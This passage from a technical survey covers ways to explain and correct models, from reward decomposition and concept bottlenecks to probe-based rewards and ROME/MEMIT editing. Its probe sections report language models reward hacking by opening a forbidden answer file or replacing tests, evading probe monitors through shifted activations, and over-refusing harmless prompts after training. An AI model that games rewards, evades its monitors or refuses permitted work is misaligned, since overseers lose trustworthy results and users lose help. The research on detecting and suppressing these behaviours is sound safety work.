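This can hide the fault that a developer is looking for. In the treasure grid from the first section, the agent with a discount factor of 0.3 gave the two treasures values that differed by only about 0.22. A step beside a pit, where a wrong move reduces the return by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, would rank far above the choice between treasures. The clips might therefore show the agent avoiding pits and leave out its mistake with the treasures. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference would be 8.62, so the choice between treasures would rank high for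 the agent that makes it correctly.

Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced in 2019, explains a choice by splitting the expected reward into types. For a self-driving car at a junction, these could be rewards for speed and arrival and a penalty for collisions.

| Action | Speed | Arrival | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
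| Brake | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The car accelerates because the total for accelerating is higher by 0.1. The table shows that the car already expects accelerating to be more dangerous, so more training in recognising danger would probably not help. Doubling the collision penalty would change the totals to −0.4 for accelerating and 0.2 for braking, and the car would brake, as long as its other expectations stayed the same. The method cannot be used on every finished agent, because the developer must be able to separate the reward into parts and train the agent to estimate each one. These estimates can also be wrong. If the car underestimated the risk of a collision, the table would contain the same error.

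Counterfactuals also work for agents. Rachum and colleagues cite a study by Olson and colleagues (2021) of an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see the position of its own ship. When non-experts looked at altered game states that would have led the agent to act differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

### Copying a policy into a tree or a set of rules

Developers can train a readable model to imitate the whole policy instead of explaining one decision at a time. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree trained only on the network's recorded games may make a small mistake and reach a situation the records do not cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and trains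 a new tree on the enlarged set. It gives more weight to situations where, by the network's estimates, a wrong action would do more harm to the result.

If developers run the finished tree in place of the network, they can read it, check it mathematically and correct a branch, which is close to what Rudin recommends. But they then have to accept any performance lost in copying the network.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules instead. Inductive logic programming searches for rules that account for a set of examples. People choose the terms that the rules may use, such as "good shelf to the north" in a simulated warehouse. A program translates the agent's recorded situations into these terms and notes which action the agent took in each situation and which actions it did not take. The learning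 program then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits these examples.

In the warehouse, two agents had to deliver requested shelves. One rule for the first agent was to move forward if it carried nothing and a requested shelf was at most one cell to the north. Another was to turn right if it carried a requested shelf and the delivery point was to the east. These rules resemble MYCIN's, and a person could easily take them for the agent's reasons.

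Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules led to the action that the agent had taken. This "activation rate" rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at its peak. The rate was higher for loading a shelf than for movements, perhaps because an agent can replace one right turn with three left turns but has no substitute for loading. When they applied the rules to agents in a larger warehouse, the rates for movements fell, while the rate for loading stayed fairly high.

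The activation rate counts the agent's actions that the rules fail to produce, but not the extra actions that they produce wrongly, so rules that allowed every action in every situation would score 100%. A developer who wanted to run the rules in place of the network would also need to know how often they produce an action the agent would not take.

### Language models as explainers

Someone still has to interpret rules and maps. Developers have recently begun to describe an agent's situation to a language model and ask it why the agent acted as it did. The answer is easy to read but may be a confabulation. This problem is separate from whether a language model's own written reasoning is faithful, because here the model is explaining another system's decision.

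Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested whether language models have enough knowledge of an agent's environment to give a correct explanation. They asked ten kinds of question, using seven small tasks that included an icy grid with holes, a river-crossing puzzle and a job-scheduling problem. For tasks of this size, they could use probabilistic model checking to go through every possible situation and compute the exact chance of success after each action. This let them mark the answers automatically, without human judges or another language model.

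| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| One situation | How likely is success from here? Does every successful run have to pass through here? |
| The available actions | Which is best? Which is worst? How do they all rank? |
| A group of situations | Does it contain one that every successful run must pass through? Does it contain a dead end? |
| Two situations | Which is more promising? Which is safer? Which one must every successful run pass through? |

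For each kind of question, the researchers selected up to 20 cases that they expected to be difficult, such as two situations with almost the same chance of success. Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, scored 0.85 on average, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and random answers scored 0.51. The small Gemma 3 1B scored only 0.43, although it matched random answers when the researchers chose the cases at random. The hardest questions were about dead ends in a group (0.59 on average) and about the worst action (0.60), which a developer may need to know about when asking why an agent failed.

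The averages combine very different scores on individual tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle but only 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. The puzzle is famous, so the model may have seen its solution in training, though the study did not test this. Gross and Spieker caution that their results may not hold for larger tasks or proprietary models, and that different wording could change the scores.

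Their questions concern the best possible behaviour in each task. The researchers regard correct answers as necessary for a faithful explanation, but such answers are not sufficient. In the treasure grid, a language model could correctly answer that the agent should go right and still be unable to identify whether the agent went left because of its discount factor or because of clipped rewards. Gross and Spieker point out that model checking can also analyse a particular policy, so researchers could ask what this agent will do and how likely it is to succeed. Those questions would test whether the language model can predict the agent's behaviour, but the developer would still have to change something and run the agent again to find out which fault was responsible.

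## Correcting a model through its explanations (from 2017)

Doctors could correct MYCIN by replacing a rule, but an explanation of a neural network gives people nothing comparable to edit. From 2017, researchers looked for ways to use people's objections to a model's explanations to correct it, mostly by retraining it. With the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a person would confirm the label "wolf" but reject the snow as a reason. The label alone would not help, since the classifier already gets these photos right.

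### Penalising a wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added such objections to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A person marks the inputs that should not matter in each training example, and training then minimises

−Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [ *A*ₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)/∂*x*ₙᵢ ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

The first term penalises wrong answers. In it, *p*ₙₖ is the network's predicted probability that example *n* belongs to class *k*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the second term, *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if the person marked input *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The rest of that term is the gradient, which simple saliency maps display, so the loss increases for every marked input that affects the network's output. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

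Suppose a bank trains a model on applicants whose income and postcode ratings, both between 0 and 1, are always equal. The correct score is the income rating, and the model computes *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × postcode. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Among these, the third term is smallest for 0.5 and 0.5, because their squares have the smallest sum. With those weights, a later applicant with an income rating of 1 and a postcode rating of 0 would get only 0.5. The gradient for the postcode is *w*₂. If the bank marks the postcode as irrelevant and counts the second term eight times as heavily as the third, the best weights that still fit the data are 0.9 and 0.1, and the applicant gets 0.9. Weighting the second term even more heavily brings the score closer to 1.

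Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. After normal training the network relied on the patch and did much worse on the test images. Marking the patch as irrelevant largely solved the problem. If nobody has marked anything, the method can train a series of models and penalise each for relying on the same inputs as the earlier ones, so that a person can choose among them.

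The penalty applies to the explanation, so a network can sometimes satisfy it without changing its behaviour. Suppose the postcode rating *p* is always 0 or 1 and adds 3*p*² − 2*p*³ to the score. The slope of this curve, 6*p*(1 − *p*), is zero at both values, so there is no penalty. But moving from a postcode rated 0 to one rated 1 still adds a full point to the score. The bank would notice this only if it changed the postcode and ran the model again.

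*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) describes a way for users to correct a program while it is learning. The program picks an example for which its prediction is uncertain and shows the user the prediction with a LIME explanation. The user can correct the label or, if the label is right but the reason is wrong, mark the parts that should not count. The program then makes copies of the example with the same label but with the marked parts changed at random. For the wolf, the copies would be photos labelled "wolf" with something else in place of the snow. This works for any type of model because it does not need gradients. The copies also stay in the training data, so later models learn from the correction too.

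Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of correction on a network that diagnosed disease in sugar beet plants. The network had relied on the nutrient medium around the leaves, and the corrections made it rely on the leaves instead. Neither kind works well when the network relies on a feature that nobody can point to, such as the sepia tone that LIME could not identify.

### Tracing a decision to its training examples

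Developers can also look for the examples from which a model learned a wrong reason, and then remove or fix them. The direct way would be to leave out one example at a time and retrain, which is far too slow for a large dataset. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. If a developer removed training example *z* from a set of *n*, the loss on a test case *t* would change by approximately

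(1/*n*) ∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here ∇L(*z*) describes how the loss on *z* responds to small changes in the weights, ∇L(*t*) does the same for the test case, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights. An example has a large influence if its loss and the test case's loss both respond strongly to the same weights, and if changing those weights raises the total training loss only slightly.

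A simple model that predicts a delivery time by averaging past times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 days will predict 10 days. The influence function estimates that removing the 40 would change the prediction by (10 − 40)/5 = −6, and removing the 4 would change it by (10 − 4)/5 = 1.2. The estimate for the 40 is too small, since the other four times average 2.5 and the actual change would be −7.5. But the 40 still has the largest estimated effect, so the developer can check that record first, and it may turn out to be a typing error for 4.

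Koh and Liang tested the method on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed most of the children under ten from the training data and kept four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples. A developer who sees this knows to collect more data on children.

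The approximation assumes that training has settled at a well-defined minimum, which large networks often do not reach. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that the estimates for deep networks could be poor, depending on the network's depth and training settings. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic nevertheless applied a faster version to language models with up to 52 billion weights. A developer who plans to delete data based on such an estimate should retrain the model and check the result.

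### Concepts that a person can overwrite

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built the explanation into the model. One part of the network turns the input into a list of named concepts, and a second part makes the decision from this list alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the decision was a grade for how severe the arthritis was. A doctor who sees that the model has missed the narrowing can enter the right value, and the second part recalculates the grade.

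The effect of this correction is predictable because the decision depends on the image only through the concept values. But it repairs only the current decision. The first part of the network will misread the next similar X-ray too, unless developers add the doctor's corrections to the training data and retrain it. Developers also have to plan for the concepts before training and collect labels for them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) showed how to add a concept layer to a trained network, but this replaces the part that makes the decision, so it does not explain how the original network decided.

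The list can also contain more information than its names suggest. Concept values are usually probabilities, and a network whose two parts are trained together can encode extra information in small differences between them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd from even digits with only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept should help on images of other digits, but the model still did well above chance on them. If a doctor replaces a value of 0.83 with 1 in such a model, the correction may erase information that the second part was using and make the decision worse.

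This leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. If arthritis produces a sign that isn't on the list, the model can either leave the sign out and lose accuracy or encode it in the value of another concept. Some designs add an extra channel for information the concepts leave out. This recovers accuracy, but the decision can then depend on that channel instead of the concepts, so overwriting a concept may have little effect.

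### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Pong is a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents which beat the game relied on the position of the opponent's paddle (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can get almost as much information from the paddle's height as from the ball.

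Suppose the agent moves to the height of the opponent's paddle. If the ball and that paddle are both at height 70, the agent is in the right place. In normal play, this agent would look the same as one that followed the ball. But if we freeze the opponent at 20 while the ball still arrives at 70, the agent waits at 20 and misses.

Delfosse and colleagues built agents that list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to a paddle, and use these relations to choose an action. They converted the last step into a decision tree, much as VIPER does, and the tree showed that the agent used the opponent's paddle. They then removed every concept that involved the opponent and trained an agent on the rest. This agent played well even when they hid the opponent, while ordinary agents failed.

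The repair was easy because the concept had a name and Pong can be won without it. Removing a concept that the agent sometimes needs will damage its play. Confirming the explanation also required an altered game, the kind of test Atrey and colleagues recommended for saliency maps.

### Repairing a policy with sentences and rules

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let people without expert knowledge correct an agent in a clone of Super Mario Bros. The agent explained its behaviour in fixed sentence patterns that gave its action, goal and reason. Users replied with the same patterns, for example by choosing a different action and saying why. Users could patch the agent repeatedly, seeing its new behaviour before each further correction, as Rachum and colleagues note. The method resembles TEIRESIAS, although the patterns limit both the agent and its users to reasons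 the designers had thought of.

LEGIBLE, which Tappler and colleagues introduced in 2025, repairs a policy without retraining it. It extracts if-then rules from the policy's behaviour, then generalises them using knowledge about the environment. For example, if a driving agent moves left when a slow car is ahead and the left lane is free, then on a symmetrical road it should also move right when only the right lane is free. LEGIBLE runs the policy while enforcing the generalised rule and measures the reward. If the reward rises, the policy was weak because it had not learned the general rule, and the developer can keep the rule as a repair.

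This raised the total reward by up to 273% on highway-fast, a motorway driving task, according to Rachum and colleagues. The network's weights stay the same, so the fault returns if someone removes the rules. Like the forced first move in the treasure grid, an added rule can also break cases the policy handled correctly. LEGIBLE guards against this by testing each rule over many runs, but it can detect damage only in situations those runs include.

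### From marked inputs to internal concepts

Nobody can mark the pixels or words that make an answer sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. But a probe can often find such a concept in a model's activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use this to extend the idea of Ross and colleagues from inputs to concepts inside the network. The authors work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Their simplest penalty is

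λ × average of ⟨∇*s*(*z*), *v*⟩²,

where *z* stands for the activations at one layer, *s* for the output that the network computes from them, and *v* for the direction of the unwanted concept. The bracket measures how much the output changes if the activations move slightly in that direction. The network may still represent the concept, but it pays for relying on it.

One test used photos of land birds and water birds. All 2,066 training photos showed land birds on land and water birds on water, so the network could fit the labels by learning either the birds or the backgrounds. The researchers found the direction for the background by pasting 64 birds onto both backgrounds and averaging the difference in activations. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. With different forms of the penalty at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%.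 This required recalculating the direction every 100 training steps. When the researchers kept the direction fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different one, where the penalty had no effect.

They also tested a case in which cleaning the data barely helped. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. A second language model judged fewer than 1% of these examples to be sycophantic, and removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. The sycophancy seems to come from the pairs as a whole, so a developer has no small group of bad examples to delete. A penalty on reliance kept sycophancy near its earlier level in the 7-billion-weight model, which still gained the abilities that this stage normally adds. The method also worked on a 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 and a 32-billion-weight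 OLMo 3.

Someone still has to identify the wrong reason, and for chest X-rays the researchers gave this task to a language model. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat it, and the classifier had learned to look for the drain. The language model examined features from a sparse autoencoder and rated how unrelated each was to the disease. It picked out drains, but also electrode leads and text at the edge of the image. Penalizing the selected features raised the classifier's accuracy on the worst group from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

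### Rewards from probes

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probes in reinforcement learning to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, a 12-billion-weight language model, in long factual texts. Another model with web search first labelled claims in Gemma's texts as true or false, and Goodfire trained the probes on these labels. During Gemma's training, one probe located the claims and another flagged those that were probably false. Gemma then wrote several possible corrections or retractions, and two more probes graded them to provide the reward. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with the web-searching model as judge.

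Goodfire reports 58% fewer false claims on 999 test prompts. Training the model to be more cautious accounts for only 10 of these percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which keeps it from building on an early mistake, and about 12.5 come from the corrections themselves. Inserting corrections reduced false claims by 24.9% even in the untrained model. Much of the benefit would therefore disappear if a developer deployed the model without running the probes alongside it.

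In the November paper, Fel and colleagues used a reward of this kind against cheating. Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. The exact number was in a file called target.txt, which the model was told not to open. The model earned nothing for failing and 0.8 + 0.2/*n* for a correct solution on attempt *n*, which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.84 on the fifth.

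Within ten updates of ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of runs to opening it in all of them, and honest solutions fell to zero. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed in a direction associated with cheating in each run. They compared each measurement with those from the other 31 runs on the same puzzle and subtracted up to 0.4 from the reward for every standard deviation above the average. At full strength, a run that cheated, solved the puzzle at once and scored one standard deviation above the average would earn 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An honest run that needed two attempts and scored one standard deviation below the average would earn 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

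With this reward, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. A random direction had no such effect. Removing the cheating runs before each update worked in only one of three attempts. The researchers then gave the same models chess puzzles with a forbidden file of solutions, without training them on chess.

| Model | Opened the chess file | Solved honestly |
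|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| After ordinary training on the number puzzles | 99% | 1% |
| After training with the cheating score | at most 0.4% | 48% to 71% |

"Honest" has a narrow meaning in the number puzzles, because a model that noticed the target was always the lowest number in the range could solve the puzzle at once without opening the file. The experiment shows that an internal signal can suppress cheating, but a simpler check might have worked too. Opening a file leaves a visible command in the log, and the comparison did not include a plain penalty for that command.

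### Whether the detector still works afterwards

*goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the general objection that training against a detector can teach a model to hide what the detector looks for. Goodfire replies that its probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training can change the text this copy receives but not the activations it produces for a given text. It also reports that the probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which suggests that training changed the model's behaviour but left its representations largely unchanged.

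Fel and colleagues compared several training arrangements. In one, the gradient passed through the probe, so training could adjust the weights directly to lower the probe's reading. In the others, the reading affected only the reward. The researchers then tested the original probe on known examples of cheating and of harmful answers. In both columns, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| How training used the signal | Cheating probe (0.98 before training) | Harmfulness probe (0.87 before training) |
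|---|---|---|
| Gradient passes through the probe | 0.57 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Reward only, read from the current model | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Reward only, read from a frozen model | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

Even in the first row, a newly fitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 for cheating and 0.84 to 0.86 for harmfulness, so the information was still present in a form the old probe could not detect. These results support using the signal only as a reward, but they give little evidence that the frozen copy protects the probe better than the current model does.

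Freezing a copy of the probe also means that training can raise the score by changing the text in unwanted ways. In the harmfulness experiments, which used two older models with seven and eight billion weights, the frozen copy's score was the whole reward. After 400 updates on one model and 1,000 on the other, the score was good, the original probe still worked and harmful answers were rare. But the models now responded to harmful requests with long moralising speeches or chains of refusals. They also answered only 40% and 58% of harmless prompts that can look dangerous, down from 98% before training.

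In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got worse results with probes that read the model's activations during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. Working code earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and answers flagged by a probe lost points. Most runs still ended with the model exploiting the loophole. The model first benefited from errors the probe already made, and later its activations shifted so that the probe's readings fell. The reward alone was enough to cause this shift, since the gradient did not pass through the probe.

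A probe's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random. An undetected hack scored 3.5 points and a detected one 0.5, so hacking scored 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Even a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones. A real probe's errors have a pattern that the model can learn during training.

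Changing how the probe was trained and used helped. A probe trained on examples of the same loophole suppressed the hacking, although the activations still shifted in runs that had not supplied its examples. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, the activations did not shift, but some runs still exploited the probe's existing errors. In a medical chat task, a simple penalty had not reduced sycophancy, but lowering the probe's threshold, using easier questions and discarding flagged answers reduced it by 22.4 percentage points. In a third task, writing biographies without invented facts, probes helped only slightly even with these changes.

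The two groups used different models, tasks and probes, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Opening a forbidden file is a single action and may be easier to recognise than a replaced test. The quality of the probe's training examples cannot fully explain the difference, because Fel and colleagues also succeeded with a direction taken from unrelated programming tasks. Wong and colleagues did not test a frozen copy of the model. This would have kept the activations that the probe reads from shifting, but the model could still have exploited the probe's existing errors.

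Both groups worked with models much smaller than the largest in use. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, puts those in the Goodfire study at roughly 1/300th of that size. He also quotes the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, who thinks the technique could be a breakthrough if its benefits justify the work of identifying the internal patterns. Part of this work would have to be repeated after training, because fitting a new probe takes labelled examples of the behaviour. Fel and colleagues had such examples from before training. If a model learned a new way to cheat, its developer would have to discover it by other means before training a new probe to detect it.

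## Editing what a network's weights store (from 2021)

Retraining a language model to correct a single fact is a lot of work, so since 2021 researchers have looked for ways to make the correction in its weights. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a second network to predict the necessary change to the weights. In later methods, researchers try to find where the model stores the fact and then calculate the change directly.

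### A layer as a memory

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of activations for each one. Every layer updates these lists using attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies a token's activations by a weight matrix and applies a fixed operation to get a list *k*. It then multiplies *k* by a second matrix, *W*, to get an output *v* = *Wk*, which the model adds to the token's activations.

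Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these layers work as memories. The list *k* is a key, such as a pattern that stands for the Space Needle, and *v* is a value containing information about it. One matrix can hold several pairs. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), returns (1, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the key (0, 1). These keys are at right angles, so neither affects what the other retrieves. A real layer probably stores more pairs than it has dimensions, in which case its keys overlap and it can return their values only approximately.

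### Finding a fact with causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that a model needs in order to recall a fact. Their method is called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the answer "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record all its activations.
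2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information on which the answer depends.

They repeat the third run, the restoration run, for each token and layer. Each score is the probability of "Seattle" in that run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

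The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. At this token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

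### Rewriting one association

To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces the value that one MLP returns for one key. The new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Here *W* is the old matrix, *k*\* is the key for the subject and *v*\* is the new value. The difference *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the change needed in the output for that key. *C* describes how the layer's keys are distributed, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. *C*⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions that many keys share. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one.

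ROME obtains *k*\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random openings. It obtains *v*\* by searching for an output that makes the new answer likely, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. The search also keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

In the two-dimensional case, let *W* be the identity matrix, *k*\* = (1, 0) and *v*\* = (0, 1), and let *C* also be the identity, so that the keys are uncorrelated. Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

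| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), overlapping with it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes each key's output by Λ times the key's overlap with *k*\*. The overlap is 0 for the second key, so its output stays the same, and 0.8 for the third, so its output changes by 0.8 × (−1, 1). Specificity depends on this overlap. If the third key belonged to another tower in Seattle, the edit would have damaged a fact that was not meant to change.

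Meng and colleagues measured such damage with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editors to insert. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The table shows percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred in paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
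| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method they tested that did well in all three columns. But Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) found that specificity dropped when a sentence about the edited subject came before a question about another subject. ROME edits also work in only one direction. After an edit that changes "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the model may still name the Space Needle when asked about Seattle's landmarks.

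### Thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT. For each layer, it calculates

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where Δ is the change to the matrix, the columns of *K*₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and *R* contains the differences between the desired and current outputs. *C*₀ describes the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count against the new ones.

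According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new facts. In the two-dimensional case with *C*₀ as the identity, MEMIT would produce the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). The edited key would return (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the new value, and the overlapping key would move only half as far as with ROME.

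MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it uses the six layers from 3 to 8. The first supplies a sixth of the desired change, the next supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until the last supplies the remainder.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. It preferred the true answer for 73.7% of similar subjects, down from 83.5% before the edits. When ROME was applied repeatedly, its performance had begun to deteriorate by the 32nd edit, and after 10,000 edits it scored about 50% on all three measures.

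### Where tracing points and where edits work

If causal tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits at that layer should work best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact separately, edited it at nine layers, and compared the results.

ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6. Edits at that layer did slightly worse on facts that tracing had located nearby (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers edit success was almost unrelated to the tracing results. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

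ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer. This left little for tracing to explain. But the result was similar for paraphrases and with other editing methods. They also varied the task, for example by erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

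Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what the other layers contribute, because each layer adds its output to the same running total. An edit may therefore succeed at a layer that played no part in the original answer, so its success does not confirm where the fact was stored. The forced first move in the treasure grid likewise worked without a correct diagnosis. Hase and colleagues still see some use in tracing, because it identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They also caution that they studied only simple facts, in models with at most six billion weights.

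### Consequences that do not follow

If someone edits a model so that it names Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son, it should also name Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests for such consequences. For example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should include the brother's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should also give the same brother to the founder of Prince's record label, who is Prince himself. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. The researchers used only edits that had succeeded and questions for which the model could supply the necessary facts.

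In GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 26.5% of the tests of logical consequences and about 38% of those that combined the new fact with another. It did much better when a question used a different name for the same person. ROME may miss consequences because, as in the two-dimensional case, a key that doesn't overlap with the edited one returns its old value even when that value should have changed.

The model gave its old answer in only a minority of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined. More often, it wrote something like "unknown" or gave a new wrong answer. They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that". On the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model, this scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME.

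Developers could use logical rules to work out the consequences of an edit and edit those too. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes one such framework, RULE-KE, but says that rule-based approaches take a lot of work to formalise and scale badly. Formalising the rules involves some of the same labour as building MYCIN.

### Damage from repeated edits

Suppose we use a second ROME edit to restore the old value of the overlapping key (0.8, 0.6), which the first edit changed in the two-dimensional case. The matrix then has the rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.36, 0.52). The overlapping key returns its old value again, but the key from the first edit now returns (0.64, 0.36) instead of (0, 1), so most of that edit is undone. The key (0, 1), which the first edit had left alone, now returns (0.48, 0.52).

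Similar damage occurs in real models. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J increasingly changed other facts. MEMIT also lost earlier edits, although only about a third as many as ROME. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most editors preserved Llama 2's general abilities for fewer than 20 edits. A few methods could handle hundreds, but 10,000 consecutive edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method completely disrupted the models.

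*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) shows that very few edits can sometimes make a model collapse, and tests this with 107 particularly difficult cases from CounterFact. Researchers later traced some of these collapses to ROME's code, which used two different versions of the key in the same formula. Correcting the code prevents that kind of collapse, but overlapping keys still cause gradual damage.

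*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent such damage by allowing only changes that have no effect on a sample of old keys. It finds the directions at right angles to all of these keys, known as their null space, and restricts the edit to those directions. In the two-dimensional case, protecting (0.8, 0.6) leaves only the direction (0.6, −0.8). An exact edit would need the rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33). The edited key then returns (0, 1) and the protected key keeps its value, but the unprotected key (0, 1) now returns (1.33, −0.33). If we protect this key as well, no direction is left and the edit becomes impossible.

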